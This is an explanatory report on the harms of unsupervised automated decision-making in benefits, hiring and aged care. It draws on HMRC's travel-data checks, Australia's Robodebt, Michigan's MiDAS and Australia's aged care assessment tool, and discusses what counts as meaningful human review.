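# Risks of unsupervised automated decisions in human resources and public administration

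## Which decisions count as made without human supervision?

Employers and public agencies use software to decide matters that managers and officials once decided case by case, such as who gets an interview, keeps a benefit or pays a fine. The software's output can take effect automatically or only after a person has weighed it. Lawyers and regulators call this use of software automated decision-making, and much of it involves no artificial intelligence.

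Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew home to England through Heathrow. Two years later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. HMRC had compared its list of claimants with government travel data. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that HMRC opened an enquiry, suspended the payment at once, and only then asked the claimant for proof of living in the country.

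Staff ran some early checks to remove lower-risk claims, but HMRC had dropped the main one, which searched payroll tax records for signs of continuing employment in Britain. Beyond the Vote (2025) quotes a letter to MPs in which John-Paul Marks, the head of HMRC, said that it makes no automated decisions to end entitlement to child benefit. Even if this is true, it may not help the family, because suspending a payment and ending an entitlement are separate decisions, and an agency can supervise one and not the other.

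### Three kinds of software

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces and that takes effect. It is an unsupervised decision if no person with the power to change it has judged it on its merits before it takes effect. Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the software is, and the range is wide:

- Fixed rules. People write the conditions in advance and the software applies them. If a camera records a car 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, the owner gets a fine of a set amount. HMRC's travel match, which picked out claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks, is of this kind.
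- Statistical models trained on past cases. Developers feed in old cases whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure works out which features went with which outcomes. A new person then gets a score, and the organisation chooses a cut-off. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and it can carry over whatever bias the old cases held. One American example, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, picks out child welfare cases with a high probability of serious injury or death.
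- Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these on huge amounts of text, and users then instruct them in ordinary words. An employer can paste in a CV and a job description and ask for a verdict, without listing criteria or collecting past cases.

*Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, distinguishes written from learned rules in much the same way and treats AI as a subset of automated decision-making. A system can also use both kinds of rule. For example, a trained model can produce a score, and a fixed rule can then reject everyone who scores under 60.

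A public office can use a language model without having it make decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* reports that Austria's employment service put a ChatGPT-based chatbot online to answer job seekers' questions, and that it steered women towards gender studies and men towards IT. The advice was bad and possibly harmful, but no one lost a benefit or a job because of the chatbot's output alone.

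### From deciding cases to designing rules

Large parts of public administration switched to fixed rules decades before AI became a common concern. The standard account is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, in which Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two Dutch agencies through the change.

They start from the "street-level bureaucrat", political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion. Discretion is an official's or manager's legal room to judge a case on its circumstances. Dutch student grant officers once had wide discretion. They knew their students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

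The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating each step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officers were formally responsible for every grant, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's result. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person reviewed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows it, applicants enter their own data, so the clerks are no longer needed.

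Traffic fines became automated faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990 cameras supplied the data, a central agency's computers issued fixed penalties, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

In such an agency, discretion passes to the designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into conditions that a computer can apply. Their choices can be unlawful. A Dutch administrative court, for example, rejected the way designers had translated the rules on students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis thought expert systems did make treatment more equal, since they aren't influenced by irrelevant details such as whether an applicant came by car. But they worried about who would hold the designers to account, and that rigid systems would produce arbitrary decisions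 by ignoring relevant facts.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which updates the earlier work, found the trend well advanced. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They did this by calculation, without anything one would call AI. Yet even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the layers of old software around them, which weakens the common assumption that fixed rules are at least readable.

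The thesis covers only high-volume "decision factories", and its evidence comes mostly from Dutch case studies. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that front-line staff keep some discretion after automation, but that their managers can no longer see them use it.

### How much human involvement is enough?

Decision support is at one end of the range. The software produces output that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. For example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager looks at the record and decides whether to issue a warning. At the other end, nobody is involved. Nominal review falls in between. The procedure includes a human step, but the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the result.

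The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted a usable test for telling them apart. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- look at the decision at a point where the review can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority to alter it;
- understand the system's logic and limits;
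- take account of the data and factors behind the result.

For a decision to count as supervised, someone must meaningfully review each person's case. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some cases unreviewed, and designing the system does not count as review. The reviewer needs all of the following: time, information, competence and authority.

The ICO's guidance covers the legal category of "solely automated" decisions, which is narrower than the definition above. It excludes software that merely applies a simple rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. This exclusion suits a study of harm poorly, because people who lose an income to a simple rule have no more chance to be heard than those who lose it to a sophisticated model.

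#### The official who approves hundreds of results an hour

An official who signs off 300 cases an hour has twelve seconds for each. AlgorithmWatch reports that when a software error cut people's benefits in Denmark, municipalities had to recheck every case by hand, and each check took between 30 minutes and three hours. Twelve seconds is enough to notice a blank field but far too short to find out whether a result is right. Such review is nominal, and the decisions are unsupervised even though an official signed them. However, if the official picks out the odd-looking files and studies them properly, those cases have had a real review and only the rest are unsupervised.

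#### The ranked list whose lower half nobody opens

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 work on recruitment, describes a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she reads only the greens and some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though a human clicked the button. A decision is even more clearly automated when nobody opens the candidate's answers.

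So supervision has to be judged for each decision, not for the process as a whole, because the same tool can support the decision about one applicant and make the decision about the next. Most of the 37 employers that the ICO contacted in 2025 thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO judged 16 of them likely to be making automated ones, according to its *Introduction* to the findings. That share is not representative of employers in general, because the ICO picked firms that looked likely to use such tools and the findings come from voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*.

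Managers with a pile of paper applications also leave some unread, but in that case no software output has determined which ones.

#### The assessor who enters data but cannot change the result

An assessor may spend an hour with the applicant and use real skill, but she only establishes the facts, and the software determines the outcome from them. The decision is therefore unsupervised. The ICO likewise holds that entering data is not meaningful involvement. Australia's tool for allotting aged care raises the same issue. Assessors can sometimes distort their entries to get the outcome they think is right, a practice that Zouridis and colleagues mention. This gives them some influence, but they have to guess the formula and misdescribe the person. An open override would let them replace the software's result in an individual case without doing either.

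A harder case is Australian unemployment payments. Until 2022, the law said officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a job seeker who persistently missed compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. But nobody changed the software, so benefits still stopped immediately once officers recorded a failure, according to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*.

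The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 964 people who lost payments this way before the responsible department paused the cancellations in July 2024, and 45 more whose payments were automatically cancelled after that. The Ombudsman found the cancellations under the amended provision unlawful. Under the framework, officials judged only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and no one considered whether to cancel the payment at all, which was the question the new law had added.

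#### The decision that a person reviews only on appeal

A decision that a person reviews only on appeal is unsupervised when it takes effect. Dutch student grants after 1986 and traffic fines worked this way. An appeal may correct the decision later, but only for people who know they can appeal and manage to do so.

Timing matters because due process gives people the right to notice, reasons and a hearing before the state takes away something they are entitled to. How much it matters depends on the harm done by waiting. A driver who can contest a fine before paying loses little by waiting, while a parent whose child benefit has stopped is short of money from the first week. HMRC changed the order in its second rollout, which began in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to prove that they are eligible before it suspends payment, which gives them something like a hearing. But if a claimant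 never sees the letter, the payment may still stop without anyone having considered the case.

### Wrong flags and rare faults

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, for example as a fraudster. The share of flagged people who are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of a population that really has the feature the system is meant to detect.

Suppose a hypothetical benefit receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are improper. A tool that catches 90% of the improper claims and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones would flag 1,800 improper claims and 4,900 proper ones, so nearly three out of four flagged people would have done nothing wrong. If 20% of claims were improper, that share would fall to about 18 in 100.

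HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout. The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed that the claimant was ineligible in 38% of these cases, and in 59% either confirmed eligibility or dropped the case after checking payroll records. In the 2024 pilot, 54% had proved ineligible. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If that is right, some of the 59% may not have been false positives. But even in the pilot, nearly half the cases did not need pursuing.

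### What employers and agencies hope to gain

The delays that automation is supposed to fix can be severe. *Technology and Public Law* cites an average wait of over 605 days in American social security cases in 2017, when 10,000 claimants died before their hearing. It also cites research on asylum cases in which some adjudicators granted 3% of applications and others 88%. Differences in caseload might explain part of such a gap, but hardly all of it, and software that treats like cases alike would stop the outcome from depending on who decides the case. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that an organisation can audit and improve the criteria in its software, which is hard to do with the habits of many officials.

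Employers are under pressure from the volume of applications. The ICO notes that applicants now use generative AI to produce them with little effort, and hiring managers turn to automated tools to review them quickly and by the same standard.

Saving money is the most direct motive for removing people from the process. HMRC forecast that its travel-data checks would return about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 that the British government normally expects from work on fraud and error. It based the forecast on the pilot, in which experienced staff searched the payroll records before HMRC contacted anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. Those staff were not available for the rollout, so HMRC brought in temporary workers. It judged the search too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC then handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in seven months.

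## How did automated systems in Australia and Michigan accuse people falsely?

HMRC's travel check stopped payments that families were still receiving, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme told people between 2015 and 2019 to repay benefits they had received as far back as 2010. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that declared people guilty of fraud.

Neither system depended on AI. The parts that did the damage were fixed rules that a clerk with a calculator could have followed. In Australia some clerks probably did so at first, because Services Australia, the agency that now runs the country's benefits, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" as the scheme's earliest version. (PAYG, or pay-as-you-go, is the Australian system for taxing wages as employers pay them.)

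### From a tax record to a debt

Australians on benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office's records show what each employer paid them over the whole year. A high yearly total may mean that someone hid earnings while on benefits, or only that they had a job in the months when they weren't claiming.

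Officials used to find out which by asking the employer. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a departmental officer who saw a discrepancy would get dated pay figures, which showed when the person had earned the money. Robodebt removed that step. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of people involved in the scheme, sets out what replaced it:

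1. The software took the person's employment income for the year from tax-office records.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year. This is income averaging.
3. It compared the averaged figure with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that she had not under-reported.
5. If she failed to prove it, the department demanded repayment of the benefit that the averaged income would have ruled out.

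Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement with the people affected, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that if someone did not pay, the government could take her tax refund, withdraw money from her bank account, sue her or add a penalty. It also used private debt collectors.

#### A worked example

For example, a casual worker might stay on one employer's payroll all year but work only 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each and A$26,000 in total. In the other 13, she claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

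Suppose a simplified income test cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would then reduce her payment by half of A$900, or A$450. The software therefore treats A$450 of each of her 13 payments as an overpayment and calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The average is just as wrong for the fortnights she worked, when it is A$1,000 too low. But she drew no benefit in those fortnights, so this second error gives her nothing to set against the false debt. Under the same simplified rules, anyone who claims for n fortnights without earning gets a false debt of

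n × 0.5 × (annual pay ÷ 26 − 100).

At a given wage, the error from averaging is largest for someone who works about half the year. There is no error for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, because the average matches their actual income.

Murphy describes the software as spreading pay over the period of employment, which is not always the whole year. That would avoid a false debt for a worker with steady pay and correctly recorded employment dates, but not for the casual worker in the example, who was employed throughout. The scheme was most likely to produce false debts for people who had done the kind of work the law encouraged, and this group was foreseeable. Austaxpolicy points out that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefit to take part-time and casual work.

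#### Who had to prove what

A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists, but here the government inferred the debt and the recipient had to rebut it. That meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, or getting a statement from a former employer, which Murphy notes was very difficult for many people. If they sent too little evidence or none, the government kept the averaged figure.

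Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023, on how the scheme differed from earlier data matching. Tax data had become the "primary source" of information about earnings, and the department could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. These were unsupervised decisions, as defined earlier. The first person to consider the case on its merits was often the recipient, who had no power to change the result.

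### What the scheme took from people

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink, the government's benefits office, took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight. She had already agreed to a payment plan. The money equalled six months' wages, and losing it left her unable to afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

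According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of victims, more than 500,000. The class action covered about 648,000 people, partly because it included those who had answered the first letter with payslips. Officials calculated their debts from the payslips instead of by averaging, and the courts have not treated these debts as unlawful.

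A debt could be unlawful even if the person did owe money. Some of the 433,000 had received too much benefit, and the government argued that this was true of four of the people who brought the class action. In *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, a 2018 article that also covers Australia, Charette reports that over 20% of the people who got letters in the early period got them by mistake or faced demands well above what they owed. That figure is for letters, and the error rate among debts based only on averaging could be quite different. The court did not have to determine that rate, because a debt based only on averaging was invalid whether or not the person owed something. The Royal Commission's final report, as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes people as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

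Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the second settlement, refers in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt. These cases don't show how often debt notices contributed to suicide, which rarely has a single cause. But the government agreed to compensate people close to those who died if they can show that the debt materially contributed to the death and that they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

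### Why it ran for four years

The government was told before the scheme started that averaging was legally doubtful. Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, while Social Services was responsible for the law and the policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law was based on a person's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. The department's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

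According to the Royal Commission passages that Beach quotes, a ministerial briefing in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on changing the law. But by 3 March, the draft proposal for cabinet said that the plan needed no legislation. It did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

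The government hurried largely because it expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching incomes. The February briefing had projected 866,857 reviews. Officers could hardly have telephoned employers about that many people without far more staff, so the lawful method would probably have eliminated the financial case for the scheme. Politics also contributed to the hurry. Morrison had presented himself in an interview as a "welfare cop", although the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

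This explains why the scheme began better than it explains why it continued. By the end of 2016, newspapers and critics were attacking its accuracy and legality, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. Several institutions could have stopped it permanently then.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt and left averaging in place for others. Murphy criticised the government for neither changing the scheme to comply with the rulings nor appealing to a court, where a loss could have ended averaging for everyone.

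The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department sent the 2014 advice and a new, more favourable one. It said Human Services had revised its plan in 2015, so legislation was no longer needed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating in line with the law, and it resumed. The Royal Commission later found that the department's explanation was false and that the new advice was wrong.

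The Australian scheme continued despite publicity. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, did not advise until September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

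The preface to the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide Robodebt's lack of a legal basis. It also lists four oversight bodies, including the tribunal and the Ombudsman, that failed to hinder the scheme at all. This is somewhat harsh on the tribunal, which got the law right about 29 times but could not make the government apply its reasoning to anyone else.

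### How it ended, and who answered for it

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income without other proof, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. A law firm filed the class action the same day. Eight days later, in a test case called *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the government consented to a Federal Court declaration that one averaged debt was invalid because the averaged figure could not have satisfied a decision-maker that the debt existed. The government's consent made this more of a concession than a contested ruling. In 2021 Murphy declared for the whole class that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income.

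From July 2020 the government refunded what it had taken and reduced the unpaid debts to zero. It then settled the class action for A$112 million, mostly in place of interest on the money it had held. Murphy wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and he approved the sum partly because he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

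The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, weakened that reading. According to the summary of its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging as used neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act. The Commission also published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class used them to seek to reopen the case, now alleging misfeasance in public office. They claimed that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to it, and knew or did not care that people would suffer.

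In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million. Of the additional money, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. Most eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of their losses and possibly receive much more. People get nothing if officials calculated their debts from their payslips. Beach thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known, than for 2015. However, he was judging only whether the settlement was fair, and the claim never went to trial.

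In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that its commissioner had mismanaged a conflict of interest. An independent former judge reconsidered the referrals and recommended investigating all six people.

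The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two of the six people it investigated had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled the Social Services officials who were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because criminal courts cannot admit key statements that people made to it. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

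The sealed chapter, which the government published once these investigations were over, goes further than the later findings. For instance, the Royal Commission had concluded that other senior officials also acted dishonestly, but the anti-corruption body heard nearly 40 witnesses in private and did not agree. The two bodies differ less about Morrison than it first appears. The Royal Commission faulted him for not asking why the legal warning had disappeared, and Canberra Daily reports that the anti-corruption body attributed his failure to notice to shortcomings in the departments. Two findings of deliberate deception still stand after the second inquiry, and they concern the two moments when an accurate account might have stopped the scheme. How far the deception extended beyond these two people is still in dispute.

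### MiDAS: silence as an admission of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had found that it might be missing millions in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years. Charette writes that MiDAS cost about US$44 million and was supposed to replace more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff.

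The agency switched MiDAS on in October 2013. Much of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from *Cahoo*, a lawsuit that claimants brought in federal court. According to midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the claimants alleged that MiDAS cross-checked records and flagged discrepancies, and that one of its rules spread a person's earnings over a longer period. This is the same fault as in the Australian example. If a worker earns US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week period and then loses her job, spreading the money evenly assigns US$500 to each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing.

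MiDAS then sent her an online multiple-choice questionnaire without explaining why it had flagged her. If she did not answer, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The claimants alleged that any affirmative choice also produced a fraud finding. Justia's summary of a later ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), says more narrowly that certain choices did. It confirms that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding, and describes the software as a set of logic trees, which makes it a fixed-rule system like Robodebt.

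An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of fraud, because a person who has found work and stopped claiming has little reason to keep checking a benefits account. The claimants also alleged that the agency often did not verify that its notices had arrived. Charette also reports that MiDAS accused some people who had never received unemployment benefits.

The consequences in Michigan were immediate and far heavier than in Australia. The agency stopped the person's benefits, demanded repayment and added a penalty of 400% of the disputed amount. Someone accused of fraudulently obtaining US$2,000 therefore owed US$10,000, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds. Some of those accused lost their homes, and false findings may have forced hundreds of people into bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*.

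People could appeal, but the change of computer systems hindered some appeals. Government Technology reports that in May 2015 a supervisor in the state's hearing system took one appeal from a judge and sent it back to the agency. The decision came from the old computer system, and nobody could re-create it for a hearing.

To the agency, the system looked successful. Suspected fraud rose to five times its earlier average, and in little more than a year the agency's income from fraud cases rose from about US$3 million to more than US$69 million. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August or September 2015 (accounts differ), under pressure from the federal government and around the time claimants sued.

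#### Was the error rate 93%, 85% or 44%?

All three figures circulate, and they cover different cases. Charette gives the results of the full review, from which the totals below follow:

| Fraud cases, October 2013 to September 2015 | Number | Share wrong | Wrong findings (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

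Carr takes the older 93% figure from a *Detroit Free Press* report of January 2017, when the agency still had about 31,000 fraud cases to review, so it can only describe the cases reviewed by then. The AI Incident Database lists a headline that put the false accusations at 20,000, which would fit a 93% error rate if the first batch held about 21,500 cases. Applying 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings overstates the number of people wrongly accused by about 14,000. The better figure for decisions the software made alone is 85%.

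The difference between 85% and 44% is weak evidence that staff caught some of the errors. The cases staff handled were not a random sample, and they may have been easier or stronger from the start. Even if staff involvement explains the whole difference, more than four in ten of the findings involving staff were still wrong.

#### What the courts gave back

Officials in the United States can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from personal liability unless they violated clearly established law. In 2019, the federal appeals court in *Cahoo* refused to dismiss the due process claim on this ground. It said that people had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property, and that new technology did not excuse officials from respecting it. At that stage, the court had to assume that the claimants' account was true. In 2023, with the evidence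 before it, the court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law.

A separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman*, did lead to compensation. A Michigan appeals court threw it out in 2017 because the claimants had sued too late, but the state's Supreme Court later allowed them to go ahead. In January 2024 a judge approved a settlement of US$20 million for about 3,000 people, an average of under US$7,000 before any deductions. The settlement left out more than nine in ten of the people MiDAS wrongly accused. The state had earlier refunded money it had taken, but a refund doesn't restore a lost home or repair a damaged credit record. In 2018, when legislators were promising a compensation fund of US$30 million or more, Charette thought about US$100 million was probably warranted.

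### Errors of arithmetic, law and management

Both systems made mistakes of three different kinds, and correcting one kind would have left the others in place.

The calculation failed because no method of dividing a year's pay can show which weeks a person worked. A more sophisticated model would have had the same problem with the same data, and so would more staff if they had to use the averaged figure. Dated pay records would have solved the problem, and Australian officials had been getting these from employers for years.

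Both systems treated a failure to reply as proof that a person owed money, which would have been a legal error even with perfect pay records. People may not reply because they have moved house or lost their payslips, and neither makes them owe more. Michigan also accused people of fraud, which requires evidence that they meant to deceive, whereas a discrepancy in the records can show at most that they were overpaid. The software could not establish intent, so the agency inferred it from silence or a ticked box.

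Managers in both places wrongly judged the systems by the money they brought in. In the accounts, a false debt that someone pays looks the same as a genuine one, and a frightened person may well pay it. The figures therefore improved as the mistakes multiplied. Successful appeals were the best sign that something was wrong, and managers could have learned a lot by checking even a few hundred unchallenged cases by hand. Michigan's agency kept defending MiDAS despite internal warnings, even as courts were overturning its findings.

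## What happens when a formula sets how much care a person gets?

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used a formula instead of human judgement to decide how much help an older person needs to go on living at home. Capable people will sometimes disagree about how much that is, and no document can settle it, whereas a person accused under Robodebt could at least hope to disprove the averaged figure with payslips showing what they earned in a given fortnight.

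Support at Home, the national programme that funds older people's care in their own homes, assesses applicants with a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A trained assessor fills it in, and a formula in the software sets the applicant's funding level and priority in the queue. The assessor can't change either result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong.

### From an interview to a funding level

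Applicants first have to wait for an assessment. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, by Australia's national auditor, puts the number waiting in October 2025 at about 113,150, with an average wait of 53.5 days. The process then runs as follows:

1. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant. This can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. Officials told a Senate inquiry that assessors did about 24% of assessments by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support*.
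2. She enters answers about the person's health, mobility and circumstances. Where the person's condition calls for it, she also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests.
3. A classification algorithm applies the legal rules to these answers and assigns one of eight levels of ongoing home support.
4. A separate algorithm assigns the priority category.
5. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve services, signs off the result.
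6. The assessor writes a support plan that fits the funding.

A person's priority rating can matter as much as their funding level. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that, in figures for 30 June 2026, everyone classed as urgent received funding within a month. Medium-priority applicants waited five to six months, and standard-priority applicants seven to eight. If the tool rates an urgent case as medium, the person may go without funded care for an extra four months or more.

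The tool is fixed-rule software. Its classification rules are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the health department said it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct the assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. But these rules are harder to judge than a speed limit because they condense expert opinion about many cases. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts looked at assessment answers and scored the level of support each person would need. A reader can see which answers lead to which level, but not whether the experts scored them correctly.

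The algorithm uses only the answers to fixed questions. Suppose an assessor writes in a free-text box that the applicant's husband, who lifts her out of bed every morning, is about to have surgery. This has no effect on her funding or priority unless one of the fixed questions also captures it. The free-text boxes do help the assessor write the support plan, as officials told the Senate, but the plan only determines how the person uses the money.

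The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the tool began setting funding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Reproducing a result means entering a person's answers and getting the same level the department assigned. An advocate who could do this could also find out which answer kept a client out of the next level and whether it was correct.

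### The official who signs the result

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has described differently how classification decisions are made. Its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), a formal notice under the Aged Care Act, states that these decisions are automated for both ongoing home support and ongoing residential care, which has its own algorithm. But in an internal email of October 2025, released with the department's *Dot points on override* (2026), an official wrote that assessment delegates would in practice make these decisions, using the information in the tool.

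David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials what the delegates were for if they couldn't change anything. Julia Atkinson, who runs home support operations at the department, called them a "check and balance". She said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

This is a real check on the data. If a man is recorded as walking unaided on the form but as using a wheelchair in the notes, a careful delegate should notice. But the decision about his funding level is still unsupervised, and the delegate's signature is only a nominal review.

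Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early departmental guidance promised them this power. Officials told the Senate that the government decided before the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the launch, to remove the override. Yet the department scheduled its message to assessment organisations about the new manual for 31 October 2025, the day before the launch.

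Under that manual, assessors may put someone on a short-term pathway, such as end-of-life care, or recommend permanent residential care, even if the tool recommends something else. They may not override the tool to move a person from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

A small trial in 2022, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people, had included an override. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

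### Why the government wanted less discretion

The old system gave assessors a lot of discretion, and the department has evidence that they used it unevenly. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that people with similar clinical needs received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at the old level four in 2024–25, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places may have frailer applicants, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

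Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent package money as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. This evidence is weaker, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a carer or are saving it for when they get worse.

The department also argues that aged care funding is limited. Suppose a region has A$10 million a year and funds 500 people at A$20,000 each. If assessors raise the funding for a fifth of them by A$10,000 each, the average cost becomes A$22,000, and the same money covers only about 454 people, leaving the other 46 to wait. An assessor sees the person she is assessing but not the people left waiting, so she has more reason to be generous than to hold back.

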